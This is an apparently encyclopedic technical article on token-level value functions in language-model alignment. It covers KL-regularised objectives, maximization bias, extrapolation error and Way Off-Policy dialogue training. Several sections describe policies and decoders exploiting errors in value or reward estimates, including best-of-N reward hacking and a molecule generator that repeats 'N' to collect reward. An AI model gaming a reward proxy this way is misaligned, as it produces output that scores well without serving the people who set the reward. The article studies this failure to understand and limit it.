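# Token-level value functions in language model alignment, and how decoders and policies exploit their errors

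## Text generation as a sequence of token choices

A token-level value function estimates, at each point in a text that a language model is writing, how good the finished text will be. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people want, use these functions to steer language models towards helpful, polite or accurate answers. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions lead to reward. People usually judge an answer as a whole, but a language model produces it in small pieces called tokens, so a value function has to turn a judgment of the whole answer into a judgment of each token.

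Engineers use value estimates in two ways. They can leave the model's weights unchanged and have the decoder, the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities, favour tokens with high estimated value. Or they can retrain the model to give those tokens a higher probability. Both methods select for high estimates, and an estimate can be high because the token is a good choice or because the estimate is wrong. Much of the research on these methods therefore concerns text that gains estimated value without getting better.

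### Tokens, the reference policy and the reward

Generated text is a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. A language model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary based on the text so far. The decoder draws one token and appends it, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

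Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. A large model with only this initial training gave the name, then continued with unrelated facts and calendar entries. A model with further training gave only the name and the dates of both terms. Further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue next-token training on a smaller set of example questions and good answers.

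Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, but it has no way to mark one complete answer as better than another. For that, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model. The reward model takes a prompt and a complete answer and returns a single number. This number is only a proxy for what people want, and a language model trained only to maximize it can end up producing degenerate text that scores well. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the one from supervised fine-tuning, and penalize the new model for departing from it. The frozen copy is called the reference policy, written π_ref. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action.

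### The token-level decision process

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) applies this framework to text. The state s is the prompt together with all tokens so far, and the action a is the next token. The new state s′ is the old text with that token appended, so the action fixes the next state with certainty, which is rarely true for a robot or a game with dice. The process stops at an end-of-text token, where the reward model gives its score. Every earlier token earns a reward of zero.

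The value V(s) is the expected future reward if a given policy continues from the text so far, s. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected future reward if token a is added to s and the policy continues from there. The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) measures how much better a is than the policy's average choice at that point.

In an invented example, the prompt asks how a lecture was, and the answer has three tokens, the last of which is always a full stop that ends the text. The reference policy opens with "Very" or "Not", each with probability 0.5. After "Very" it adds "clear" or "dull", each with probability 0.5. After "Not" it adds "bad" with probability 0.25 or "good" with probability 0.75.

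| Finished text | Probability under π_ref | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Very clear. | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Very dull. | 0.25 | 0.0 |
| Not bad. | 0.125 | 0.8 |
| Not good. | 0.375 | 0.0 |

Under the reference policy, the value of the text "Very" is 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5, and the value of "Not" is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The value of the bare prompt is the average of these two, 0.35. In the answer "Not bad.", choosing "Not" has a Q-value of 0.2 and an advantage of 0.2 − 0.35 = −0.15, so it is a slightly poor opening. Choosing "bad" next has a Q-value of 0.8 and an advantage of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The full stop doesn't change the value, so its advantage is zero. The advantages divide the credit for the final reward among the three choices, and they add up to 0.45, which is the reward of 0.8 minus the 0.35 expected at the start.

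### The penalized objective and its solution

The reference policy is not the goal, of course. The aim is a policy π that earns more reward without straying too far from π_ref. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at a state s is

KL(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ).

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on tokens that π_ref considers unlikely. The objective is to maximize

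E_π[ R − β Σ_t KL(s_t) ],

where R is the reward for the finished text, the sum runs over its tokens, and β is the KL penalty weight, the price of departing from the reference policy. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, point out that the sum of the token penalties equals, on average, the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over complete answers. This holds as long as later rewards count as much as earlier ones, which is the normal practice for text. One can therefore pose the same problem token by token or answer by answer.

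The solution follows by working backwards. Fix a state s and suppose that Q(s,a) is already known for every possible next token, where Q counts the best obtainable reward from then on, less any later penalties. The remaining task is to choose the probabilities π(a|s) that maximize

Σ_a π(a|s) [ Q(s,a) − β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) ],

subject to their adding up to one. Introduce a Lagrange multiplier μ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(a|s) to zero:

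Q(s,a) − β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) − β − μ = 0.

Solving for π(a|s) gives π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β), divided by a factor that is the same for every token. The factor has to make the probabilities add up to one, and this forces β + μ to equal

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( Q(s,a)/β ).

The optimal policy is then

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β ).

V(s) is the soft value. It first appears as a normalizing constant, but it is also the value of the state. Put π* back into the square bracket above, and the bracket equals V(s) for every token, so the maximum itself is V(s). That supplies the Q-value one token earlier. Since appending a token leads to exactly one new text,

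Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′),

with r zero everywhere except at the end of the text, where V(s′) is zero because nothing follows. Starting from the final rewards, these formulas fill in every state back to the prompt. Decoding papers often write the exponent with a guidance strength λ in place of 1/β, so a large λ corresponds to a cheap departure from the reference model.

In the lecture example with β = 0.2, the soft value is 0.76 for the prompt, 0.86 for "Very" and 0.53 for "Not". The probability of opening with "Very" rises from 0.5 to 0.84. After "Not", the probability of "bad" rises from 0.25 to 0.95. The new policy's expected reward is 0.96, and subtracting its penalty of 0.20 gives the prompt's soft value of 0.76.

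The parameter β controls how strongly the penalty holds the policy to π_ref. As β shrinks towards zero, the largest Q-value dominates the sum inside the logarithm. The soft value V(s) never exceeds this Q-value and falls short of it by at most β times the negative log-probability of the best token under π_ref. That gap vanishes with β, so V(s) becomes a hard maximum and the policy always picks the best token, however unlikely it is under π_ref, provided its probability is not zero. When β is very large, exp(Q/β) is close to 1 + Q/β, so the soft value tends to the average of Q under π_ref. The exponent (Q − V)/β goes to zero, and π* falls back to π_ref. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the soft value as an interpolation between the ordinary value of the reference policy and the best achievable reward.

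| β | Soft value of the prompt | Probability of opening with "Very" | Probability of "bad" after "Not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

### Two conventions for Q

Papers define Q differently. The definition above leaves out the reference model's probability of the current token, so the policy formula multiplies by π_ref afterwards. Rafailov and colleagues instead add β log π_ref(a|s) to the Q-value. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) do the same in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, but also divide the sum by the penalty weight, c, and call the result Ψ.

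The reference policy can be included in the Q-function by setting Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s), which leaves the soft value and the policy unchanged. Because exp(Q̃/β) = π_ref exp(Q/β), the soft value becomes V(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q̃(s,a)/β), and the policy becomes π*(a|s) = exp((Q̃(s,a) − V(s))/β). In the example at β = 0.2, "bad" after "Not" has Q = 0.8 and Q̃ = 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.25 = 0.52. Both versions give a soft value of 0.53 and a probability of 0.95 for "bad".

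Under the second convention, a rare token can have a low Q̃ even when it leads to an excellent answer, and a decoder that multiplies π_ref by exp(Q̃/β) counts π_ref twice.

### Learning the values

Four possible answers are easy to list, but a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, the size used in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), allows eight trillion texts of just three tokens. A neural network therefore has to estimate the values from a sample, and the main choice is which number to use as its training target.

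Monte Carlo regression trains the network to predict, at every token of a finished text, the reward that the text actually received. Lambert illustrates this with an answer that scores 0.73. The target is 0.73 at every position, while the network's predictions rise from 0.45 at the first token through 0.55, 0.62, 0.68 and 0.71 to 0.73. With this method, the first token gets an advantage of 0.73 − 0.45 = 0.28.

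Bootstrapping trains the estimate at one state towards the estimate at the next, so the target for Q(s,a) is r(s,a) plus the network's own V(s′). With the same numbers, the first token would get credit only for the one-step rise, 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, and the later tokens would share the rest. A bootstrapped target is less noisy because it does not depend on which tokens are sampled later in the text, but any error in the next estimate passes backwards. Brown and colleagues describe a trade-off between the full return, which has no bias but high variance, and the one-step return, which has high bias but low variance. They use a weighted mixture because the reward model scores only the end of a text, and one-step targets carry that information back too slowly.

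The two kinds of target can also converge on different values. Monte Carlo regression learns the average return of the continuations in the data. Bootstrapping with a maximum, or a soft maximum, over the next tokens learns the value of continuing well. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a film review that should sound as positive as possible. "The movie was" leads to "a good time", with a reward of 0.5. "The movie wasn't good" leads either to "I disliked every minute", with a reward of −1, or to "It was fantastic!", with a reward of +1. If most reviews with the second opening continue negatively, its average value is low, and a decoder that uses averages picks "was". Repeated bootstrapping with a maximum gives the second opening a value of 1.0, the reward of its best continuation.

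Snell and colleagues work offline, as Jaques and colleagues did with their dialogue models. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains on a fixed collection of texts and rewards and cannot write new texts to see how they score. Jaques and colleagues wanted to test a dialogue model before releasing it, since members of the public can teach a live system inappropriate behaviour. But offline training provides no new data to correct mistaken estimates, including the arbitrary ones a network gives to tokens that the collection does not cover (extrapolation error).

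### Whole answers, tokens and utterances

The action can also be a complete answer, with the prompt as the only state, and several common methods use this formulation. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, was originally derived this way.

Best-of-N sampling, the simplest whole-answer method, draws N complete answers from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. It needs no token values and no training of the language model, but it generates N full answers for every one that the user sees. In the lecture example, the best of four draws has an expected reward of 0.81, against 0.35 for a single draw. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence between this procedure and the reference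 policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a formula that earlier papers had treated as the exact value. For N = 4 the bound is 0.64, and the actual divergence in the example is 0.52. They also showed that the chosen answer beats a single fresh draw at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 80% for N = 4. Because the bound on KL divergence grows only logarithmically with N, best-of-N is a natural baseline for methods that use token values.

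Whole-answer credit is also common in training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm associated with the first ChatGPT, trains a value network alongside the model and gives each token its own advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now popular for training models to reason, drops that network and compares several answers to the same prompt. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) explains that, for agents that act over many turns, every token in a GRPO trajectory then shares one advantage, whether it was decisive or filler. Lambert adds that many versions of the training code for reasoning switch off the KL penalty. Whether to treat each token or the whole answer as the action is therefore still an open choice, and token-level values need to be useful enough to justify the extra computation.

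In a conversation, a middle option is to treat each utterance as one action. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) explains that when tokens are the actions, a reward at the end of a long conversation must propagate back through a great many steps. On one of its tasks, the token-level method of Snell and colleagues took more than ten days to converge, while supervised training on the better examples took less than a day. Treating utterances as actions leaves far fewer steps, but there are too many possible utterances to compute a maximum over them. *ArCHer* learns a value function over utterances and uses it in place of a reward model to train the token-by-token policy within each turn. *ATPO* (2026) uses the same two-level structure for medical dialogue, with the assistant's complete reply as the large action and its tokens as the small ones.

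## How errors in token values are amplified

When each token is an action, a 100-token answer takes 100 decisions, and a neural network's estimate of each value is at least slightly wrong. This value error is the gap between a token's estimated value and the scores that follow from choosing it. It is separate from reward error, which is the gap between a finished text's score and what people want. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, attribute all the error in standard reinforcement learning from human feedback to the reward, on the grounds that a model learning from its own fresh samples gets accurate advantages. Methods that learn token values from a fixed dataset have both kinds of error.

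Value errors that average to zero matter little unless they affect which tokens are chosen. In token-level methods, they affect the choice in the decoder, in the gradient training of a policy, and in bootstrapped training targets that take a maximum or soft maximum over the value estimates for the next token. In each case, an overestimated token is more likely to be selected than an underestimated one, so the errors of the selected tokens no longer average to zero.

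### Maximization bias

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the maximum inside a training target. They studied Q-learning, which trains Q(s,a) towards the immediate reward plus the largest Q-value in the next state, multiplied by a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that each estimate in the next state equals the true value plus noise with a mean of zero. Some estimates are then too high and others too low, and the maximum tends to land on one that is too high. If n actions have equal true values, and the errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, the target is too high by an average of

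γ ε (n − 1)/(n + 1).

Leaving γ aside, that is a third of ε for two actions, two thirds for five, and almost all of it for 20,000.

The bias is greatest when the actions are equally good, and it disappears when the best action is better than the others by more than the noise. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected little bias in games, where few moves are good, and more in navigation, where many movements lead to similar places. Writing is probably closer to navigation, since a sentence usually has several equally good continuations.

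Bootstrapping then passes the bias back to earlier steps. In a robot simulation by Thrun and Schwartz, one type of network often produced values more than 10 above their targets, although the largest possible reward was 1. They also calculated that, for Q-learning to find the best path with five actions, the error ε must stay below 0.0094 for a path of 60 steps and below 0.00055 for 1,000 steps. Those limits depend on discounting, which brings the values of neighbouring states closer together, so they don't carry over to text, where later rewards normally count in full. But without discounting, nothing shrinks the bias, and a bias of c per step grows to c times the number of remaining tokens.

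In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) point out that inflated values do not always lead to worse choices, since raising all values equally leaves their ranking unchanged. They found that DQN, a Q-learning system that plays Atari games, estimated values far above the returns it earned. In two games with extreme overestimation, its scores dropped when the overestimation began. Using one network to choose the action and another to evaluate it gave more accurate estimates and much higher scores on several games.

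Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, explain that noise in value estimates does harm when the difference in value between the best action and another is about the size of the noise. If the difference is much larger, the estimates still rank the actions correctly. If it is tiny, choosing the wrong action loses almost no value. Bootstrapping makes the problem worse, because a clearly bad action can look best if it leads to states with heavily inflated values.

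### Extrapolation error

The noise in that analysis affects every action alike, whereas extrapolation error falls mainly on actions missing from the data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trace it to the bootstrapped target for Q(s,a), which uses the network's estimate for an action a′ that the dataset may never show in the next state. The error can go in either direction, but taking the maximum over actions selects the overestimates. An online learner would try the overrated action, observe the lower return and correct its estimate, but an offline learner cannot try the action.

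To show the effect, Fujimoto and colleagues trained two learners with the same algorithm on the same data from a simulated hopping robot, but let only one of them control the robot. The learner without control did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the other's stayed stable. A learner trained on a million steps from an expert also failed to learn, and soon switched to actions that the expert would not have taken.

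Nor did more data. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained on expert data for a simulated running robot and found negative returns alongside enormous positive value estimates, even after they enlarged the dataset. They describe the accumulation with a recursion. Let ζ_k(s,a) be the total error after k rounds of training, and δ_k(s,a) the error in fitting the latest target. When an action leads to exactly one next state, as in text,

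ζ_k(s,a) ≤ δ_k(s,a) + γ max_a′ ζ_{k−1}(s′,a′).

Each round can carry over the worst error from the next state and add its own fitting error δ. This fitting error is likely to be largest for unseen actions, because training never reduces it there.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, in a finite problem with deterministic transitions, a policy that takes only actions recorded in the dataset has no extrapolation error. Text generation also has deterministic transitions, since each chosen token is appended to the text. But almost every text longer than a few tokens occurs at most once in a dataset, so a model that followed this rule strictly could only copy recorded answers. Language model methods therefore use looser constraints, such as the KL penalty or conservative Q-learning's penalty on high estimates for tokens outside the data.

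### Selection by decoders and by trained policies

A decoder that uses fixed value estimates does not train on its own choices, so its errors do not feed back into the estimates, but it can still choose badly. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-N sampling on simulated robots, where they could control the size of the error. The candidates were short action sequences, and a deliberately flawed simulator scored them. On a task with a frying pan, raising N from 5 to 75 increased the average predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the true score of the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

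Across all 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 still raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a scorer without faults. A flawed scorer lost about half of the available gain on average and made results worse on some tasks. Choosing a candidate at random, with higher probability for higher scores, did better than always taking the top one. With one type of fault, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%.

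*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting more strongly on an imperfect reward must eventually make answers worse. Token-level decoding, including beam search over the values implicit in a DPO model, applies this selection at every step rather than once per answer.

A policy trained by gradient steps takes no explicit maximum, but Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that it too ends up with overestimated values. Their argument compares two small updates from the same starting policy. One follows the gradient of the estimated value Q̂ and produces π_est. The other follows the gradient of the true value Q and produces π_true. Each update does best on its own measure. If Q̂ is not too low on average for π_true, it follows that

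E[Q̂(π_est)] ≥ E[Q̂(π_true)] ≥ E[Q(π_true)] ≥ E[Q(π_est)].

The estimate for the policy that training produces is therefore too high, or at best exact. One small step adds little overestimation, but the value network then learns from the new policy's actions, and the next update can reinforce an overrated action. The study used continuous actions and deterministic policies, and its experiments showed clear overestimation on two simulated walking robots. The inequalities require only that each gradient step improves its own objective, so the same reasoning applies to token probabilities.

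How often training alternates between estimating values and improving the policy also matters. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, compared an iterative method with a single round, which estimates the value of the policy that produced the data, improves on it once and stops. On a simulated hopping robot with data from a moderately skilled policy, the single round scored 83.3 and the iterative method 54.2. They explain the gap by treating each error as an extra reward. If ε(s,a) is the error that the dataset causes at each step, then

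Q̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) + E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ε(s_t,a_t) ],

so every round of improvement makes the policy better at collecting ε. The errors are larger away from the data, and the policy moves there. With data from a random policy, though, the iterative method won on a simulated running robot, by 16.3 to 6.9. Repeated bootstrapping spreads useful information as well as errors, which is also why it finds the good ending in the film review example of Snell and colleagues.

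### Large vocabularies and long texts

Jaques and colleagues compare their dialogue vocabulary of 20,000 tokens with a typical video game, which may offer eight actions. Current vocabularies are larger, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. If errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the largest error averages about 1.4σ among eight actions, 4.0σ among 20,000 and 4.4σ among 128,000. Maximization bias therefore grows slowly once the vocabulary is large.

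Coverage is much worse, because a recorded text shows only one next token at each position, and the network has to extrapolate the values of the other 19,999 in a 20,000-token vocabulary. Every extra token adds another selection and another chance to leave the texts that the data covers. Jaques and colleagues saw this in a dialogue model trained by ordinary Q-learning on fixed data, which began to produce implausible phrases that the data did not contain.

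### A worked example with normal errors

Suppose that every possible answer has a reward of zero. Every token's true value is then zero, and any estimated gain comes from error alone. Let the estimate for token a be Q̂(s,a) = ε_a, and suppose that, across tokens drawn from π_ref, the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². A decoder reweights the tokens with guidance strength λ:

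π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(λ ε_a).

Under π_ref, the density of the errors is proportional to exp(−ε²/(2σ²)). Multiplying it by exp(λε) and completing the square gives a density proportional to exp(−(ε − λσ²)²/(2σ²)). The chosen token's error therefore still has variance σ², but its mean rises from zero to λσ².

The soft value follows from the average of exp(λε) under π_ref, which is exp(λ²σ²/2) for a normal distribution:

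V̂(s) = (1/λ) log E_ref[ exp(λε) ] = λσ²/2.

The correct answer is zero. The KL divergence from the reference policy is

KL = λ E_π[ε] − log E_ref[ exp(λε) ] = λ²σ² − λ²σ²/2 = λ²σ²/2.

With bootstrapping, V̂(s) becomes the target for the previous token. Adding a constant to every estimate in a state raises that state's soft value by the same constant, so each backup adds another λσ²/2 to the error. The table uses σ = 0.1 and λ = 10 (β = 0.1).

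| Quantity | Per token | Over 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| True reward gained | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence, soft reweighting | 0.5 nats | 50 nats |
| Inflation of the value, soft backup | 0.05 | 5 |
| Inflation of the value, hard maximum over 20,000 equally likely tokens | 0.4 | 40 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a true value of 5 is impossible, yet an error of 0.1 per estimate is enough to produce an estimate of 5. The hard maximum is eight times worse, which fits the argument of Jaques and colleagues that a soft backup overestimates less. The departure from the reference policy is also very large. Under the bound of Beirami and colleagues, best-of-N sampling would need more than 10²² draws to reach a KL divergence of 50 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural).

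If the texts can differ in length, the inflation favours long ones, because the estimate for continuing includes a backup for each remaining token and the estimate for ending includes none. Monte Carlo regression avoids this build-up because its targets are the actual rewards, here all zero. A decoder using the Monte Carlo estimates would still choose tokens with an average error of 0.1, at a divergence of 0.5 nats per token.

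### Where the example is idealized

Maximization bias is largest when the true values are equal, and errors in real networks are neither independent nor equally large. An error shared by all next tokens cancels in the reweighting, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor. In the backup, however, the full error carries into the state's value, which can distort the choice of the previous token.

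Correlated errors can make the bias much smaller or much larger than independent errors do. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved a lower bound that holds without independence. If m actions have equal true values, and the errors average zero with a mean square of C, the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With 20,000 tokens and C = 0.01, this bound is 0.0007. If one token instead carried nearly all the error, it could be overrated by 14. The bias of 0.4 for independent errors lies between these values. Thrun and Schwartz noted that errors in real networks depend on one another, and that the effect is hard to quantify.

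The example also spreads π_ref over many tokens, whereas a language model often puts nearly all its probability on one. If a single token has 90% of the probability, the expected inflation of a soft backup falls from 0.05 to about 0.013. The formulas also fail at high guidance strength. At λ = 40 they give a mean error of 0.4 for the chosen token, which is about the largest error among 20,000 tokens. At higher λ, the result approaches the hard maximum.

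Larger errors on rare tokens have the opposite effect. Suppose that tokens with 1% of the total probability have σ = 0.3, and the rest have 0.1 as before. At λ = 10, a rare token's average weight rises by a factor of exp(4.5), or about 90, and a common token's by only 1.6. The decoder then picks a rare token 36% of the time, the mean error of those picks is 0.9, and the inflation per backup nearly doubles to 0.093. A hard maximum does not use π_ref and would choose a rare token almost every time if the vocabulary contained many of them.

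The normal distribution matters too, because extreme errors are very rare under it. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are more common, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high estimated reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence by producing the extreme cases only occasionally. They then scored tens of thousands of token sequences with two reward models and found mostly normal-looking distributions. An adversarial search for high-scoring sequences also found little to exploit. Using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the reward by 0.026. Those measurements cover scores for complete sequences, but token values add extrapolation error, which need not follow a normal distribution.

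## KL-control for dialogue

KL-control, which is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, was applied to music generation before dialogue. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017) used a neural network that wrote melodies one note at a time. Its melodies wandered and often got stuck on a single note. To correct these faults with reinforcement learning without erasing what the network had learned from real songs, they kept a frozen copy of it as the reference policy, which they call the prior and write p(a|s). Jaques and colleagues applied the method to chatbots in 2019 under the name Way Off-Policy learning, and ran a larger test with human raters in 2020.

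### Melodies and molecules

The melody network learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note. The reward gave points for following rules from a composition textbook: staying in key, resolving large leaps, playing short motifs and repeating them, and not repeating one note too often. A melody can obey all these rules and still be dull, so the method relied on the prior for whatever the rules left out.

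The method used three copies of the trained network. One became the Q-network. Another became the target network, which is updated slowly and supplies the value of the next state during training. The third stayed frozen and supplied the prior p(a|s). Because the Q-network starts from the trained weights, its initial outputs are the trained network's unnormalized log-probabilities, so a policy that samples in proportion to the exponentials of those outputs starts out identical to the prior.

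The team compared three learning rules. The simplest is ordinary Q-learning with log p(a|s) added to the reward, which favours notes that were likely in the original songs. The second, Ψ-learning, also adds −log π(a|s), which rewards the policy for varied choices and completes the KL penalty. The third, G-learning, trains the network on the reward part alone and multiplies by p(a|s) when it picks a note. Ψ-learning and G-learning thus correspond to the two conventions for Q, with and without the prior inside the value, and give the same policy in exact arithmetic.

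All three rules cut the share of notes in overlong repeats from 63.3% to below 0.1%, and raised the share of notes in motifs from 5.9% to about 70% or more. A fourth network, trained on the rules alone, chose notes no more probable under the prior than random picks from the 38 available actions. The three networks trained with the prior stayed closer to the songs. In a study with 192 ratings, listeners preferred the melodies of all three to those of the original network, and preferred Q-learning and Ψ-learning to G-learning. The G-learning melodies were chaotic, with 28.7% of their notes out of key, and still contained runs of the same note. Jaques and colleagues attributed the runs to the direct multiplication by the prior, which strongly favours repeated notes. Since the formulas for Ψ-learning and G-learning agree in theory, the gap between their results must come from how well the networks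 approximated them.

They also tried the method on molecules written as strings of characters. The prior produced a valid string 30.3% of the time and the tuned network 35.8%. The tuned molecules were easier to synthesize, but a broader score for resemblance to real drugs fell from 0.678 to 0.417 because the network favored simple, carbon-heavy strings. During development, the network also learned to collect reward by repeating the one-letter molecule "N" or writing a long chain of carbon atoms. Those strings did score well, so the fault lay in the reward rather than the value estimates. The prior did little to prevent this because it already gave carbon a high probability, and the team had to add penalties by hand.

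A program can score a melody or a molecule immediately, so the network could learn by trial and error. A chatbot's reward may depend on a person's reaction, so the dialogue project trained its model offline instead.

### Way Off-Policy learning

In the dialogue version, the state is the whole conversation so far, including the bot's unfinished reply. When the bot ends its reply, the person's answer joins the conversation, so the state after the last token depends on what the person says. The dataset records only one of the many answers the person might have given, and the training target for the last token includes the value of the bot's next opening word after that recorded answer. The answer also affects the reward directly, because laughter or positive sentiment in it increases the reward.

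The Ψ-function obeys the backup

Ψ(s,a) = r(s,a)/c + log p(a|s) + γ log Σ_a′ exp Ψ(s′,a′),

where c is the KL penalty weight and γ the discount factor. The policy picks token a with probability proportional to exp Ψ(s,a). The last term, a log-sum-exp, is the soft value of the next state divided by c. It contains the entropy term, since under this policy

log Σ_a′ exp Ψ(s′,a′) = E_π[ Ψ(s′,a′) − log π(a′|s′) ].

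When a token has very low probability under the language model, its log p is a large negative number, and the policy will choose the token only if the estimated future reward is high enough to offset it. KL-control therefore limits extrapolation error, because most tokens that the data doesn't cover in a given state also have low probability under a good language model. Jaques and colleagues also tested KL-control Q, a variant that puts the two penalty terms into the reward of a standard Q-learner.

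They set γ to 0.5, which is unusually low for text. This limits how much errors build up, because a bias of b at every backup adds up to at most 2b, however long the reply. But it shrinks real rewards just as quickly. If the reward arrives at the end of a reply, the value ten words earlier includes only about a thousandth of it, so the values can steer little more than the last few words.

The second safeguard is a pessimistic target. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units on each pass. Jaques and colleagues left it on while computing targets, ran the target network five times, and took the smallest value for each token. If the five values follow a normal distribution, the smallest is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. The minimum therefore lowers a token's value more when that value varies more between passes, and the variation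 is meant to be largest where data is scarce. Taking the minimum does not correct an error that all five passes share.

The human ratings provide little evidence that the minimum helped on its own. Adding it to plain offline Q-learning raised the total from 8.70 to 9.38 with one base model and lowered it from 11.91 to 11.07 with another, and both changes were well within the margin of error. Jaques and colleagues credit it with a modest gain in fluency, although fluency fell from 2.85 to 2.15 in their main comparison.

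### Restricting the candidates instead

Fujimoto and colleagues' batch-constrained Q-learning limits extrapolation error differently. It learns which actions are likely in the data, samples a few of them and takes the one with the highest Q-value. Jaques and colleagues built a version for discrete tokens, DBCQ, as the strongest baseline for their own method. DBCQ samples candidates from the same language model and uses the same dropout minimum, but omits the original's small adjustments to continuous actions, which have no counterpart for words.

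DBCQ is best-of-N sampling applied to single tokens, with a learned value in place of a reward model. It can make a token at most N times as likely as it was under the language model, but this limit applies to each token separately, so the divergence can add up over a reply. With ten candidates, the bound of Beirami and colleagues allows 1.4 nats of divergence per token, or 42 nats over 30 tokens, the maximum reply length in the dialogue study.

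DBCQ's larger weakness is in its values. KL-control includes log p(a|s) in the quantity the network learns, whereas DBCQ uses the prior only to select candidates. Jaques and colleagues found that, without the KL penalty, a learner's divergence from the language model grew quickly and kept growing throughout training. They argue that DBCQ's Q-network drifts in the same way until its values for ordinary language become unrealistic, and it then picks badly among sensible candidates. The resulting bot had the lowest fluency score of all, 1.49 out of 7, and its fairly high diversity score of 3.22 came from near-random text. In the same study, DBCQ matched or beat both imitation and plain Q-learning at balancing a simulated pole, but that task has only two actions.

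### The 2020 experiment

To collect data, Jaques and colleagues put more than 40 dialogue models online and let people chat with them about anything. The models differed in architecture and training, and had learned from film scripts or casual Reddit conversations. Removing profanity, one-character messages and invalid input left 45,179 of the 46,061 pairs of user message and bot reply.

People could vote replies up or down but rarely did, so the team computed 30 automatic measures of each exchange and kept eight that were higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones. Four describe the bot's own text: positive sentiment, asking questions, and avoiding repeated words within a reply and across the conversation. Two measure positive sentiment and laughter (strings such as "ha" or "lol") in the person's answer. The last two measure how similar the bot's reply is to the person's message.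 The final reward was a weighted sum, with 0.15 for each of the repetition and similarity measures and 0.10 for each of the others. Conversation length, a common measure of engagement, was excluded because upvoted replies did not score higher on it.

The language model was a recurrent network with 76.6 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Each reinforcement learning bot started from its weights and trained for about half an hour on a single GPU. The researchers chose the stopping point and the reward weights by chatting with the candidate bots.

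They then recruited 80 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. After at least six turns with a bot, each person rated its quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7 each, for a total between 5 and 35. Forty people rated each bot. A second round had 45 raters per bot and used a stronger language model, with 95.4 million parameters and extra training to follow sentiment and topic.

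| Bot | Total, first language model | Diversity, first language model | Total, second language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no reinforcement learning | 16.03 | 4.05 | 18.59 |
| KL-control Q | 12.18 | 2.65 | 13.98 |
| KL-control Ψ | 11.30 | 2.30 | 14.67 |
| DBCQ | 10.17 | 3.22 | 10.58 |
| Batch Q with dropout minimum | 9.38 | 1.60 | 11.07 |
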